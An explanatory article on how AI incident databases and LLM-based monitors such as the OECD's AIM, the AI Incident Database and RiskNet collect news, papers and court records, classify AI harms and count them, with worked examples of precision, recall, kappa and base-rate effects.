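# Automated monitoring of AI harms from news and public text

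## AI incidents and the databases that record them

Automated monitoring of AI harms uses software to find, sort and count public reports of damage in which artificial intelligence played a part. Most of these reports are news articles, but some are court records, research papers and posts by people who use AI. In newer monitors, a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and labels each text.

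Few laws require anyone to report AI harms, so monitors have to learn which harms occur, how bad they are and whether they are growing largely from what journalists and others choose to publish. The European Union's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish those reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and only the most serious events. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of one other law, New York's, which takes effect in 2027.

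According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harms, how much AI is in use (the "exposure") and how often each unit of use causes harm. If twice as many people talk to chatbots and nothing else changes, the count should roughly double, although the chatbots are no more dangerous than before. If newspapers lose interest in chatbots, the count falls even though AI is no safer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). AIM's monthly counts have risen, while the OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but neither figure is a rate of harm.

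### What counts as an incident

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats them. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm must be of one of these kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health
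- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. "AI system" here means any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The term includes self-driving cars and hiring algorithms as well as chatbots.

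The other definition in common use comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection maintained by human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. This is broader in two ways. The editors record what public sources allege without ruling on whether it is true, and they include near harms, where events could readily have ended in harm if something outside the system had not stopped them. It is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that has started to thrash about, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The editors file dangers that have not yet produced an event as "issues", separately from incidents. Issues are close to the OECD's hazards, and *Lessons for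 Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to align the two categories.

A case from Phoenix, Arizona, illustrates the difference. On 7 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. Nobody reported a collision or an injury. The editors of the AI Incident Database recorded the event as an incident in *Incident 1541* (2026), but under the OECD's definition it is a hazard because no harm followed. AIM labelled a similar event a hazard for the same reason in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), after a Waymo car narrowly missed a toddler in a crosswalk. A count of robotaxi incidents in AIID therefore includes near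 misses that a count of AIM's incidents leaves out. Adding AIM's hazards to the count would include these near misses, but also many other events.

A written definition does not settle every label. In December 2026 AIM listed a romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan, in which someone used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man for funeral expenses. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. The case looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, but AIM labelled it an incident because AI had a direct role in the attempt, even though the harm was "narrowly averted". Atherton and McGregor give an almost identical example of near harm, in which a bank employee interrupts a voice-cloning scam. The man in Miaoli may have suffered distress, which might count as harm, but AIM's explanation did not rest on that. Its label seems closer to AIID's definition than to the OECD's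 own.

### Who runs the databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up for the purpose, runs the AI Incident Database. Its founders took aviation as one model. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because airlines and regulators study both. The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known computer security flaw a single reference number.

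Anyone may submit a report to AIID, meaning one article, post or document that describes an incident. An editor then checks whether the report concerns a specific event and an identifiable AI system, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the event is new, the editor opens a numbered incident and writes a short neutral summary. If it is already in the database, the editor attaches the report to the existing number. A lawsuit or a regulator's notice about an old event therefore usually doesn't increase the count of incidents.

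AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes itself as an independent, open, public interest initiative. It publishes its repository as a spreadsheet that anyone can copy. Its stated scope is wider than AIID's because it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Its numbering had reached at least 1,449 by September 2024.

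An OECD expert group on AI incidents develops AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial-scale service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". LLMs then classify the events with AI-related tags as incidents, hazards or neither. Each entry on the public list, including the Miaoli case, has a machine-written explanation of its label. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles claim.

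The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that doesn't collect its own reports but uses those AIID's editors have already accepted. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using LLMs to classify these reports along five taxonomies, which produces standardised data for tracking trends. MIT has begun to test the LLMs' classifications against expert readers.

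### How large they are

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held a little over 750 incidents in 2024, drawn from more than 3,000 reports, according to Paeth and colleagues. Its editors added 109 incidents in the three months to the end of April 2026, which brought the numbering to 1470 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). They added 148 more in the following quarter, which brought it to 1618, according to that quarter's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The highest incident number visible since then is 1853, on the database's *Light-rail systems* page, for an event of 16 November 2026. This slightly overstates the total, because editors retire a number when they find that two records describe the same incident.

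These additions can come months after the events. The editors opened the Phoenix record on 18 June, more than five months after the car drove onto the tracks. Atherton also warns that clusters in a batch partly reflect what the editors happened to research. For instance, the May to July batch contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because he had gone back through the local press there.

AIM listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 6 December 2026, more than ten times AIID's number. The OECD's account of its method gives two figures for how many AIM adds a day, about 10 and about 30. The list had about 19,027 entries in mid-November and grew by a little under 30 a day from then to 6 December, which fits the higher figure. AIID's editors added slightly more than one incident a day in the quarter to April.

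AIM and AIID count different things, so the tenfold gap between their totals does not mean that AIM records ten times as much harm. Of the first 17 entries on AIM's list on 6 December, 11 were hazards, including a warning from the head of MI6 about catastrophic risks, an investor's warning about human extinction, and Tesla's plans for autonomous driving by 2027. AIID's rules exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios without an event by default, so few of these would be admitted. Two of the six incidents were accounts of AI-assisted cybercrime across a whole country (Hungary and Brazil), and AIID normally files a pattern without identifiable cases as an issue rather than an incident. Seventeen entries from two days are a small sample, and the news that week was full of fears about encryption, but they are enough to show that the totals are not comparable. Both totals also miss whatever the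 press does not cover.

### From article to count

An automated monitor first collects text, for example from a news feed. It then picks out the few items that describe an AI incident or hazard from the many that only mention AI. AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day to find about 30 incidents and hazards. Next, the monitor groups reports of the same event, classifies each event by features such as the type and severity of harm, and counts the results by month, country or category. Mistakes in one step affect the steps after it. If the feed misses an event, no later step can recover it, and if the monitor splits reports of one event into two groups, it counts the event twice. AIM's list for 4 December 2026, for example, has two entries on what is evidently the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

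Researchers score these steps with a few standard measures, which the following invented examples illustrate.

**Precision** is the share of flagged events that are real incidents or hazards, and **recall** is the share of real incidents or hazards that the monitor flags. Suppose that 30 of a day's 1,000 events are incidents or hazards, and the monitor flags 40 events, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 24/40, or 60%, and its recall is 24/30, or 80%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a monitor that flagged nothing would still be right about 970 of the 1,000 events. Recall is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to search the 960 unflagged events for the 6 missed cases instead of just reading the 40 flagged ones. A monitor can also miss a fifth of the real cases and still overstate the total, as this one does by reporting 40 when there were 30.

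**Quadratic weighted kappa** describes agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, such as severity from 1 to 4. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same incident, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference if one pairs every score from the first rater with every score from the second. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

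Suppose an expert rates four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM rates them 1, 2, 3 and 3. They differ by one point on the last incident, so $D_o$ is 1/4. The sixteen possible pairings give a $D_e$ of 2, and kappa is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. If the LLM instead rates the last incident 1, putting the worst case in the mildest class, $D_o$ rises to 9/4, $D_e$ rises to 2.5, and kappa drops to 0.1. Percentage agreement is 75% in both cases, because the raters agree exactly on three of the four incidents. When nearly all incidents belong in the same class, $D_e$ is small, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the ratings are correct, since two raters can agree and both be wrong.

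**Embeddings and cosine similarity** help with grouping articles. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, with texts of similar meaning getting similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the lists together number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose one article about the Phoenix robotaxi is (3, 4, 0), a second article about it is (4, 3, 0), and an article about a deepfake investment scam is (0, 3, 4). Each list has length 5. The two robotaxi articles score (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, while the first robotaxi article and the scam article score (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. A monitor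 could treat pairs that score above some threshold as candidates for the same group.

They are only candidates, because two summaries can have similar meanings without being about the same event. Incident 1853 in AIID, from November 2026, is also about a Waymo car that stopped on rail tracks, but in San Diego. Its summary would presumably be very similar to the Phoenix one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1539* (2026) concerns a Zoox robotaxi that strayed into the opposing lane and hit nothing, yet the site's automatic list of textually similar incidents includes a fatal Tesla crash from 2018. AIM therefore uses cosine similarity only to find the ten nearest existing entries, and an LLM then judges whether any of them belongs with the new one.

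## Collecting the text: news feeds, academic papers and court records

A monitor can count a harm only if it collects a text describing that harm. Most monitors start with news, and the form in which they receive it affects which articles they miss. Event Registry groups and tags articles before sending them to AIM. GDELT, a news index, gives researchers links, and they have to fetch the articles. Common Crawl News is an archive of the articles themselves.

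### News feeds

Event Registry tags each event with concepts. The OECD takes only events tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars or facial recognition, so the LLMs that classify events don't process the rest. If a local paper reports that a family lost its benefits through a "computer error", when a fraud-scoring model actually made the error, the story will probably have no AI tag and AIM will miss it.

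It is unclear how much of the world's news this feed covers. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method AIM used until November 2024, the roughly 150,000 articles that Event Registry processes each day are in English. But when the OECD launched AIM, it wrote of 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. The larger figure may include every language. If AIM draws only on the English articles, it would miss harms in Brazil or Indonesia that nobody reports in English.

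AIM also stops adding articles to an event after four days. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage, and it warns that later articles will probably become a separate event. Four days is probably enough for a car crash, but it works less well for a wrongful arrest, where the public may first learn from a lawsuit a year later that facial recognition played a part. If AIM picks up the lawsuit, it will probably record it as a new event with a new date.

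GDELT (the Global Data on Events, Location and Tone Project) indexes online news from many countries, and researchers can search it with their own software. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used it in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* to compare how outlets in six countries cover AI risks. To choose search terms, they looked up "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence" in The New York Times, extracted the most frequent words and phrases from the results, and picked out 31 that concerned AI. Doing the same with 2,724 articles from the AI Incident Database added only nine more.

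Searching GDELT for the 40 terms produced 921,057 web addresses for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. To exclude aggregators and press-release services, Allaham and colleagues kept only addresses from a list of 1,064 news sites compiled by Media Cloud, a media research project. This removed four-fifths of the addresses. The list covers 177 countries, with an average of about six sites each, so it presumably also excludes many small newspapers that do their own reporting.

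That left 178,172 articles, of which the researchers could download 31,252. The rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls or sign-up forms. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards free outlets. It may also lean towards recent articles, since a page from 2022 has had longer to disappear than one from 2024, and this could make coverage seem to grow faster than it did. Downloading each article on the day it appears should avoid most dead links, but not paywalls.

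Common Crawl News gives researchers access to news articles that an automated crawler has already fetched. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of AI incidents that a team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications built mainly from English and Chinese news. Its Common Crawl stream began with 674 million articles from 2022 to 2025. The table compares this stream with the GDELT study.

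| Collection | Stage | Articles left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl News (RiskNet) | All articles | 674 million | – |
| | AI-related, by keyword | 2.30 million | 0.34% |
| | On AI risk | 390,000 | 17% |
| | Describes a concrete event | 80,200 | 21% |
| GDELT (six-country study) | Addresses matching a keyword | 921,057 | – |
| | From a listed news outlet | 178,172 | 19% |
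| | Text downloaded | 31,252 | 18% |

RiskNet keeps about one article in 8,400, while Allaham and colleagues kept about one in 30. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Allaham and colleagues started with articles that already matched a keyword and Zhang and colleagues started with all kinds of news. Unlike losses from dead links, RiskNet's final cut is based on content. An LLM sets aside commentary, policy analysis and ethical debate, which may be worth reading but don't report a particular incident.

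### What the keyword filter misses

The keyword stage accounts for nearly all of RiskNet's reduction, discarding 99.7% of the Common Crawl articles. The software extracts the most prominent keywords from each article and compares them with a list of more than 100 AI terms, including the names of technologies, models and products. A single match is enough to keep the article. This takes little computing power and avoids running an LLM on hundreds of millions of articles about other subjects. But the filter will miss an article if the AI terms it uses aren't on the list, as might happen with a new product. It can also miss an article that mentions AI only in passing, such as a long court report with one sentence about a face-matching program, because the term may not rank among the article's top keywords.

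To measure these losses, Zhang and colleagues ran the filter on 9,561 reports from AIID and AIAAIC, the two human-edited collections. It kept 9,138 of them, a recall of 0.9557.

This is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how well the filter catches harms that neither collection had found. Articles get into AIID and AIAAIC because somebody recognised that they were about AI, so they are likely to use AI vocabulary prominently. If both collections had missed another 5,000 articles about AI harms, and the filter caught only 40% of those, its recall over all 14,561 articles would be 76%, but the test would still give 96%. RiskNet also takes in the AIID and AIAAIC reports directly, so the test measured recall on articles that don't have to pass the filter. Recall is unknown for the Common Crawl articles, which do have to pass it.

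Reading a sample of the articles the filter discarded would test it directly, but harms are very rare among them. If the filter had missed 20,000 reports of concrete events, they would make up about one in 34,000 of the discarded articles, and someone who read 10,000 of these at random would probably find none. It might be more practical to sample text where unlabelled AI harms are likely, such as court reports and stories about benefit disputes.

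The choice of feeds can matter as much as the filter. RiskNet has about 264,700 reports of concrete events, and roughly 177,000 of them come from a commercial feed of Chinese news rather than from Common Crawl. The vendor supplied 2.98 million articles that it had already selected as negative news about AI, so an outside company did the initial filtering, as Event Registry does for AIM. The feed starts in October 2023, so a chart of RiskNet's reports by month would probably jump then even if the number of events had not changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing countries or languages report the mix of sources alongside the counts.

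### Submissions by people

People who submit a report to the AI Incident Database fill in a public form with the report's web address, title, author, dates and full text. The database's AI News Digest automatically gathers recent articles as candidates, but a person still has to submit them.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to save the complete text of each report, so the evidence survives if the original page disappears. For the report that establishes a new incident, they prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing. When two reports are equally good, they choose the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall, so readers can check the record themselves. Editors can still add a paywalled article if it has unique information, so AIID loses less to paywalls than Allaham and colleagues did.

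People can also submit cases that a keyword filter would miss. Someone who knows that a benefits agency used a scoring model can submit a story that doesn't mention AI prominently, provided that another source establishes the model's role. But somebody has to notice the case first. Atherton and McGregor ask editors, when feasible, to search local outlets and regulators' sites and to use non-English search terms, because the cases easiest to find tend to be famous ones reported in English.

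### Academic papers

Researchers sometimes document harms that no newspaper has covered, but finding their papers among the millions published each year takes a lot of screening. Medicine has a lot of experience with this from systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Two people usually read thousands of titles and abstracts and discard most of them. LLMs can now do much of this work. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) reports that its system achieved 96.7% sensitivity (recall) and 97.9% specificity (the share of irrelevant papers correctly rejected), compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for pairs of human reviewers.

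When relevant papers are rare, even a screening method with high specificity selects many irrelevant ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 papers document a harm from AI. At the rates that Cao and colleagues measured, an LLM would find 48 of them but also select about 209 irrelevant papers, so fewer than one in five of the papers it selected would be relevant. A person would still have only 257 papers to read instead of 10,000. Performance might be worse in practice, because medical reviews address narrow questions about, say, one drug and one disease, while harm from AI could appear in papers from almost any field.

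The European Medicines Agency runs a programme that could be a model for a permanent service. Since 2015 it has searched the medical literature for suspected adverse reactions to several hundred common active substances. Staff add the cases they find to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects. A valid case needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. RiskNet sets a similar minimum for news articles, which must have a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place.

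None of AIM, RiskNet and AIID has a comparable programme for journals. AIM collects news. RiskNet collects news, trending topics and records from the two existing incident collections. AIID can include a paper if someone submits it. Searching journals for AI systems would be harder than searching for medicines, because a drug has a standard name, while a doctor or lawyer writing about an AI system may call it "the chatbot" or "decision support software" and never identify the product.

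Such a service would also have to separate papers that document harm from systems in use from papers that only demonstrate a flaw in a laboratory. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack counts as an issue rather than an incident. A deceptive image made for a demonstration is usually an issue too, but it becomes part of an incident if someone circulates it to defraud investors.

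Legal research tools provide examples of both a hazard and an incident. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested leading AI tools for lawyers and found that they gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. These results are evidence of a hazard, since nobody had filed the answers in court. In April 2026 a federal court in California documented an incident when it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a filing with three invented cases. Charlotin, who keeps a database of such decisions, lists the tool involved as Lexis's Protégé.

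Some papers fit neither description neatly. If researchers audit a hiring system and find that it rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, they have documented harm in use, but they may be unable to identify any particular applicant or decision. AIID's editors file such aggregate studies as issues. This keeps the incident count tidy, but a paper about thousands of people may add nothing to it, while a news story about one person adds an incident. Even a perfect screen of the literature would therefore leave a lot of academic evidence out of the incident totals.

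### Court records

Court decisions are a particularly good source on harm from citations invented by AI systems. When a lawyer or litigant files a document containing them, the judge often describes what happened in a dated public decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these decisions in a database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction and tagging. Many rows in the database credit an outside contributor.

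Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. This is usually a fake citation, but it can also be a false quotation or some other generated argument. An opponent's allegation isn't normally enough, though he makes some exceptions. He doesn't try to track all use of AI in court filings, or fake citations that AI didn't produce.

The database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

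Charlotin's collection of cases involving invented citations is now larger than the whole AI Incident Database (AIID), where the highest visible incident number is 1853. AIID's editors also treat an invented citation as an incident once someone files it in court. AIID would lack about 480 of Charlotin's cases even if all its records were about invented citations. Most of them are about other things, so it must lack far more. This gap suggests that a general collection can miss many cases even when the evidence is public, official and easy to recognise.

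Charlotin's database also covers countries unevenly. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October and counted 1,492 American cases out of 2,184, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is strong because court information is more accessible there, so the share is poor evidence that American litigants are especially careless. The records also often don't identify the product at fault. Vaquill found that the tool was marked "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers.

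Separate counts of the same country give some idea of what each collector misses. The two big American legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, attach a warning to decisions that discuss citations that AI probably invented. At the start of June 2026, UNC Law Library compared the number of warnings with Charlotin's American total:

| Collection | Federal cases | State and territorial cases | Total |
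|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three collections have nearly the same number of federal cases, but Westlaw has fewer than half as many state cases as Charlotin. Some of the difference may come from what each collector chooses to include, but we would also expect this pattern if state decisions were harder to find, so Charlotin probably misses some too.

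The librarian who made the comparison had been following these cases with an automatic alert for the wording of Westlaw's warning. The alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording. Keyword searches of news can fail in the same way when journalists adopt a new term, and anyone who doesn't check for this could mistake the drop in results for a fall in harm.

A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 entries by 28 October, up from the two or three cases Lee knew of in February 2025. Lee, a barrister, uses a looser rule that includes suspected and disputed uses of AI as well as confirmed ones, and he counts research entries rather than unique judgments. Adding his total to Charlotin's would count some cases twice and mix two standards of proof.

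All these collections depend on a court noticing the fake citation and writing about it, as UNC Law Library points out. Nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed or how many AI-assisted filings there are. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but the number of decisions isn't enough to tell without those other figures.

Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 appear to show a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert wrote. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but late discovery could explain part of the fall. The four counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years if he assigns cases to quarters by decision date. But the database had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so he must have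 found about 230 of the older decisions afterwards. The third-quarter count will probably rise too as he finds more decisions from those months.

The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, along with an open submission process. At 2026 rates, Charlotin's cases alone would add four or five entries a day to the 30 or so that AIM now finds in the news. Unless the OECD separated the sources in its charts, the new entries would look like a sudden increase in AI incidents.

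## Deciding whether an article reports an AI incident

Most news about AI, such as stock market reports, opinion columns and coverage of product launches, doesn't report any harm from it, so a monitor has to pick out the few articles that belong in its database. AIM uses LLMs to judge whether an AI system has caused harm or plausibly could, while RiskNet uses an LLM to judge whether an article describes a concrete event.

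### AIM's steps

Since November 2024, AIM has labelled events first from a summary and then from the articles themselves. The OECD describes the process on its methodology page:

1. A small LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards events that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard.
2. A larger LLM, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
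3. The same two models label the event's articles one by one, using their content instead of the summary.
4. The event takes the most common label among its articles. If GPT-4o first called an event an incident, but two of its three articles come out as hazards, AIM lists it as a hazard.

Step 1 avoids running the larger model on every event, but the events it discards are presumably never reconsidered. If the summary of a wrongful arrest leaves out the facial recognition match that led to it, AIM will probably miss the case, even if every article explains the match.

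The vote in step 4 should correct some mistakes. If each label were right 80% of the time and the mistakes were independent, the majority of three labels would be right about 90% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because newspapers often reprint the same agency story and the same model reads every copy. The vote can also overturn a correct label. For example, if one newspaper reports that a chatbot's advice put someone in hospital and two others speculate about what such chatbots might do next, the majority label is "hazard", even though somebody was hurt.

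The rule is less clear when only some of an event's articles are unrelated. The OECD writes that an event becomes "unrelated" if none of its articles is an incident or a hazard. Read literally, this means that one article labelled a hazard could keep a ten-article event on the list even if the other nine were unrelated. Events with more coverage would then be more likely to be included by mistake. If each article had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an event with ten articles would have an 18% chance of at least one.

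The September 2025 and December 2026 versions of the OECD's methodology page name the same models, but AIM may no longer use them. The page lists three categories, while the explanations on the OECD's public list in December 2026 also refer to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which the page doesn't mention. Either the OECD simplified the categories on the page from the start, or it has since changed the LLMs' instructions and may have changed the models too.

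Before November 2024, Event Registry identified incidents with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model related to Google's BERT, after training it to classify sentences. According to the OECD, software first found the people, companies and products named in a sentence and marked two of them. The model then estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving that pair. In one example, a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked Chevrolet and killed a 22-year-old, the model should flag the pair "Autopilot" and the victim's name. This method would presumably struggle with a story about "a hospital's software" and "a patient", in which nobody is named, or with one that spreads the facts over several sentences. The OECD is relabelling the older entries with LLMs so that the two periods are comparable.

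### Concrete events and general discussion

In RiskNet, an LLM reads each AI-related article once. If the article concerns an AI risk, the LLM also extracts details such as who was involved, what happened and what harm followed. Zhang and colleagues count the article as an event report only if these details include a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. They file the remaining articles about AI risk as "discussion".

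They require these details because the software then uses them to group reports of the same event. It can match two reports of a robotaxi crash by company, city and date. Two articles about the rise of voice-cloning fraud have no such details, and the software might link them to each other and to dozens of separate fraud cases just because the wording is similar.

RiskNet separates event reports from discussion, which differs from the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards. The OECD classifies a robotaxi's near miss as a hazard because nobody was hurt, but RiskNet can classify it as an event report, since it records separately whether the harm was real or potential. AIM lists AI-assisted fraud across Brazil as an incident, while RiskNet would probably classify the same article as discussion because the article identifies no particular fraudster. RiskNet's event reports are therefore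 closer than AIM's full list to what the editors of the AI Incident Database accept.

The requirement also excludes some real harms. If a whistleblower says that a benefits agency's software wrongly cut off thousands of people, but the journalist can't find out what kind of software it was, the article may be excluded because it doesn't establish that an AI system was involved.

To test the LLM, Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 articles at random from a large collection of AI-related news. Two people labelled each article, and a third settled disagreements.

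| Class | Articles | Share | LLM's precision | LLM's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about AI risk | 1,400 | 70.00% | 0.9874 | 0.9479 |
| Discussion of AI risk | 407 | 20.35% | 0.7830 | 0.9484 |
| Event report | 193 | 9.65% | 0.9018 | 0.7617 |

The LLM labelled 163 articles as event reports, 147 of them correctly. It missed 46 of the 193 real event reports, almost a quarter. The totals in the table imply that it labelled at least 34 of these 46 as discussion, so it classified most of the missed reports as being about AI risk but not as describing a concrete event. A more complete collection could be made by rechecking only the discussion articles, 7% to 9% of which were really event reports, instead of all the AI news.

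Zhang and colleagues also report a precision of 0.9550 and a recall of 0.9717 on the easier question of whether an article concerns AI risk. The precision looks like a mistake. In the test above, the LLM recognised 583 of the 600 articles about AI risk, which gives the reported recall, but it put 656 articles in the two risk classes, so its precision was 583/656, or 0.889. The figure 0.9550 matches the share of all 2,000 articles that it correctly classified as being about AI risk or not. If both results come from the same sample, as seems likely, the reported "precision" is really accuracy, which is higher because it also counts the LLM's correct rejections among the 1,400 irrelevant articles.

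### Why precision falls when incidents are rare

The precision of 0.9018 was measured on a sample in which almost one article in ten was an event report. The same LLM would have lower precision on a feed where event reports are rarer, because it would find fewer real events and mislabel more other articles.

The LLM wrongly labelled 16 of the 1,807 other articles as event reports, a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. If $p$ is the share of articles that are event reports, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

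$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 articles, with $r$ and $f$ as measured in the test.

| Real event reports | Found | False alarms | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 965 (9.65%, as in the test) | 735 | 80 | 815 | 90% |
| 300 (3%) | 229 | 86 | 315 | 73% |
| 100 (1%) | 76 | 88 | 164 | 46% |

When only 1% of the articles are event reports, more than half of the flagged articles are false alarms, even though the LLM is no worse at classifying any given article. The LLM also undercounts events by 16% in the first row and overcounts them by 64% in the last. In the middle row its total is almost right, but only because the false alarms offset the events it missed. Because false alarms add to the total, more harmless AI news can raise the incident count without any new incidents.

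RiskNet's own data are closer to the middle row than to the test. Its LLM kept 80,200 event reports from Common Crawl News, or 3.5% of the AI-related articles. If the error rates from the test hold there, precision is about 75%, and roughly 20,000 of those event reports are false alarms. This estimate is rough because it depends on just 16 mistakes in the test, which are compatible with anything from about 11,000 to 32,000 false alarms, and because error rates may differ between sources. Even so, the 90% precision measured in the test can't be assumed to hold for RiskNet's event reports.

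AIM also looks for rare items. It keeps about 30 (3%) of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events it analyses each day, though the OECD's page also gives a figure of 10 (1%). If AIM had the same error rates as RiskNet's LLM, and 30 of each day's 1,000 events were real incidents or hazards, it would keep about 31 events, of which 23 would be real. If only 10 were real, it would keep about 16, and more than half of those would be false positives.

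AIM's true error rates could be higher or lower than this. It labels whole events rather than single articles, and its second reading should remove some false alarms. It also accepts hazards, which need not be concrete events. Still, a monitor that searches 1,000 events a day has to be very accurate, because even a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would add about nine wrong entries to AIM every day.

### Checking the entries on AIM's list

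AIM's machine-written explanations let readers compare its labels with the OECD's definitions, although an LLM can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Of the first 20 entries on the OECD's list in early December 2026, 8 were incidents and 12 were hazards. The table includes six of these entries and two from the OECD's list in late November.

| Entry | AIM's label | Best label under the OECD's definitions |
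|---|---|---|
| Fabric seller in Vietnam uses ChatGPT to copy a designer's work | Incident | Incident |
| AI-assisted fraud causes large losses in Brazil | Incident | Incident, as a "series of events" |
| Tesla plans worldwide autonomous driving by 2027 | Hazard | Hazard, read literally |
| Investor warns that AI could cause human extinction | Hazard | Probably unrelated |
| Bank staff and police stop a romance scam in Taiwan | Incident | Hazard |
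| SAP considers at least 10,000 layoffs as it turns to AI | Incident | Hazard at most |
| Iranian state media publish an AI-made video of attacks on US companies | Hazard | Hazard, or an incident if the threat itself is a harm |
| US officials face accusations of blocking investigations into chip smuggling | Incident | Unrelated |

The Tesla label follows from the definition. A hazard can be any "circumstance" in which the development or use of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and self-driving cars can injure people. But "plausibly" sets no minimum probability, so almost any announcement about self-driving cars, humanoid robots or military drones would qualify. AIM also lists Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and Japan's deployment of interceptor drones. A more accurate LLM wouldn't remove these entries, because the LLM is applying the definition as written. To exclude them,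 the OECD would have to narrow the definition, for instance by requiring that something has already gone wrong.

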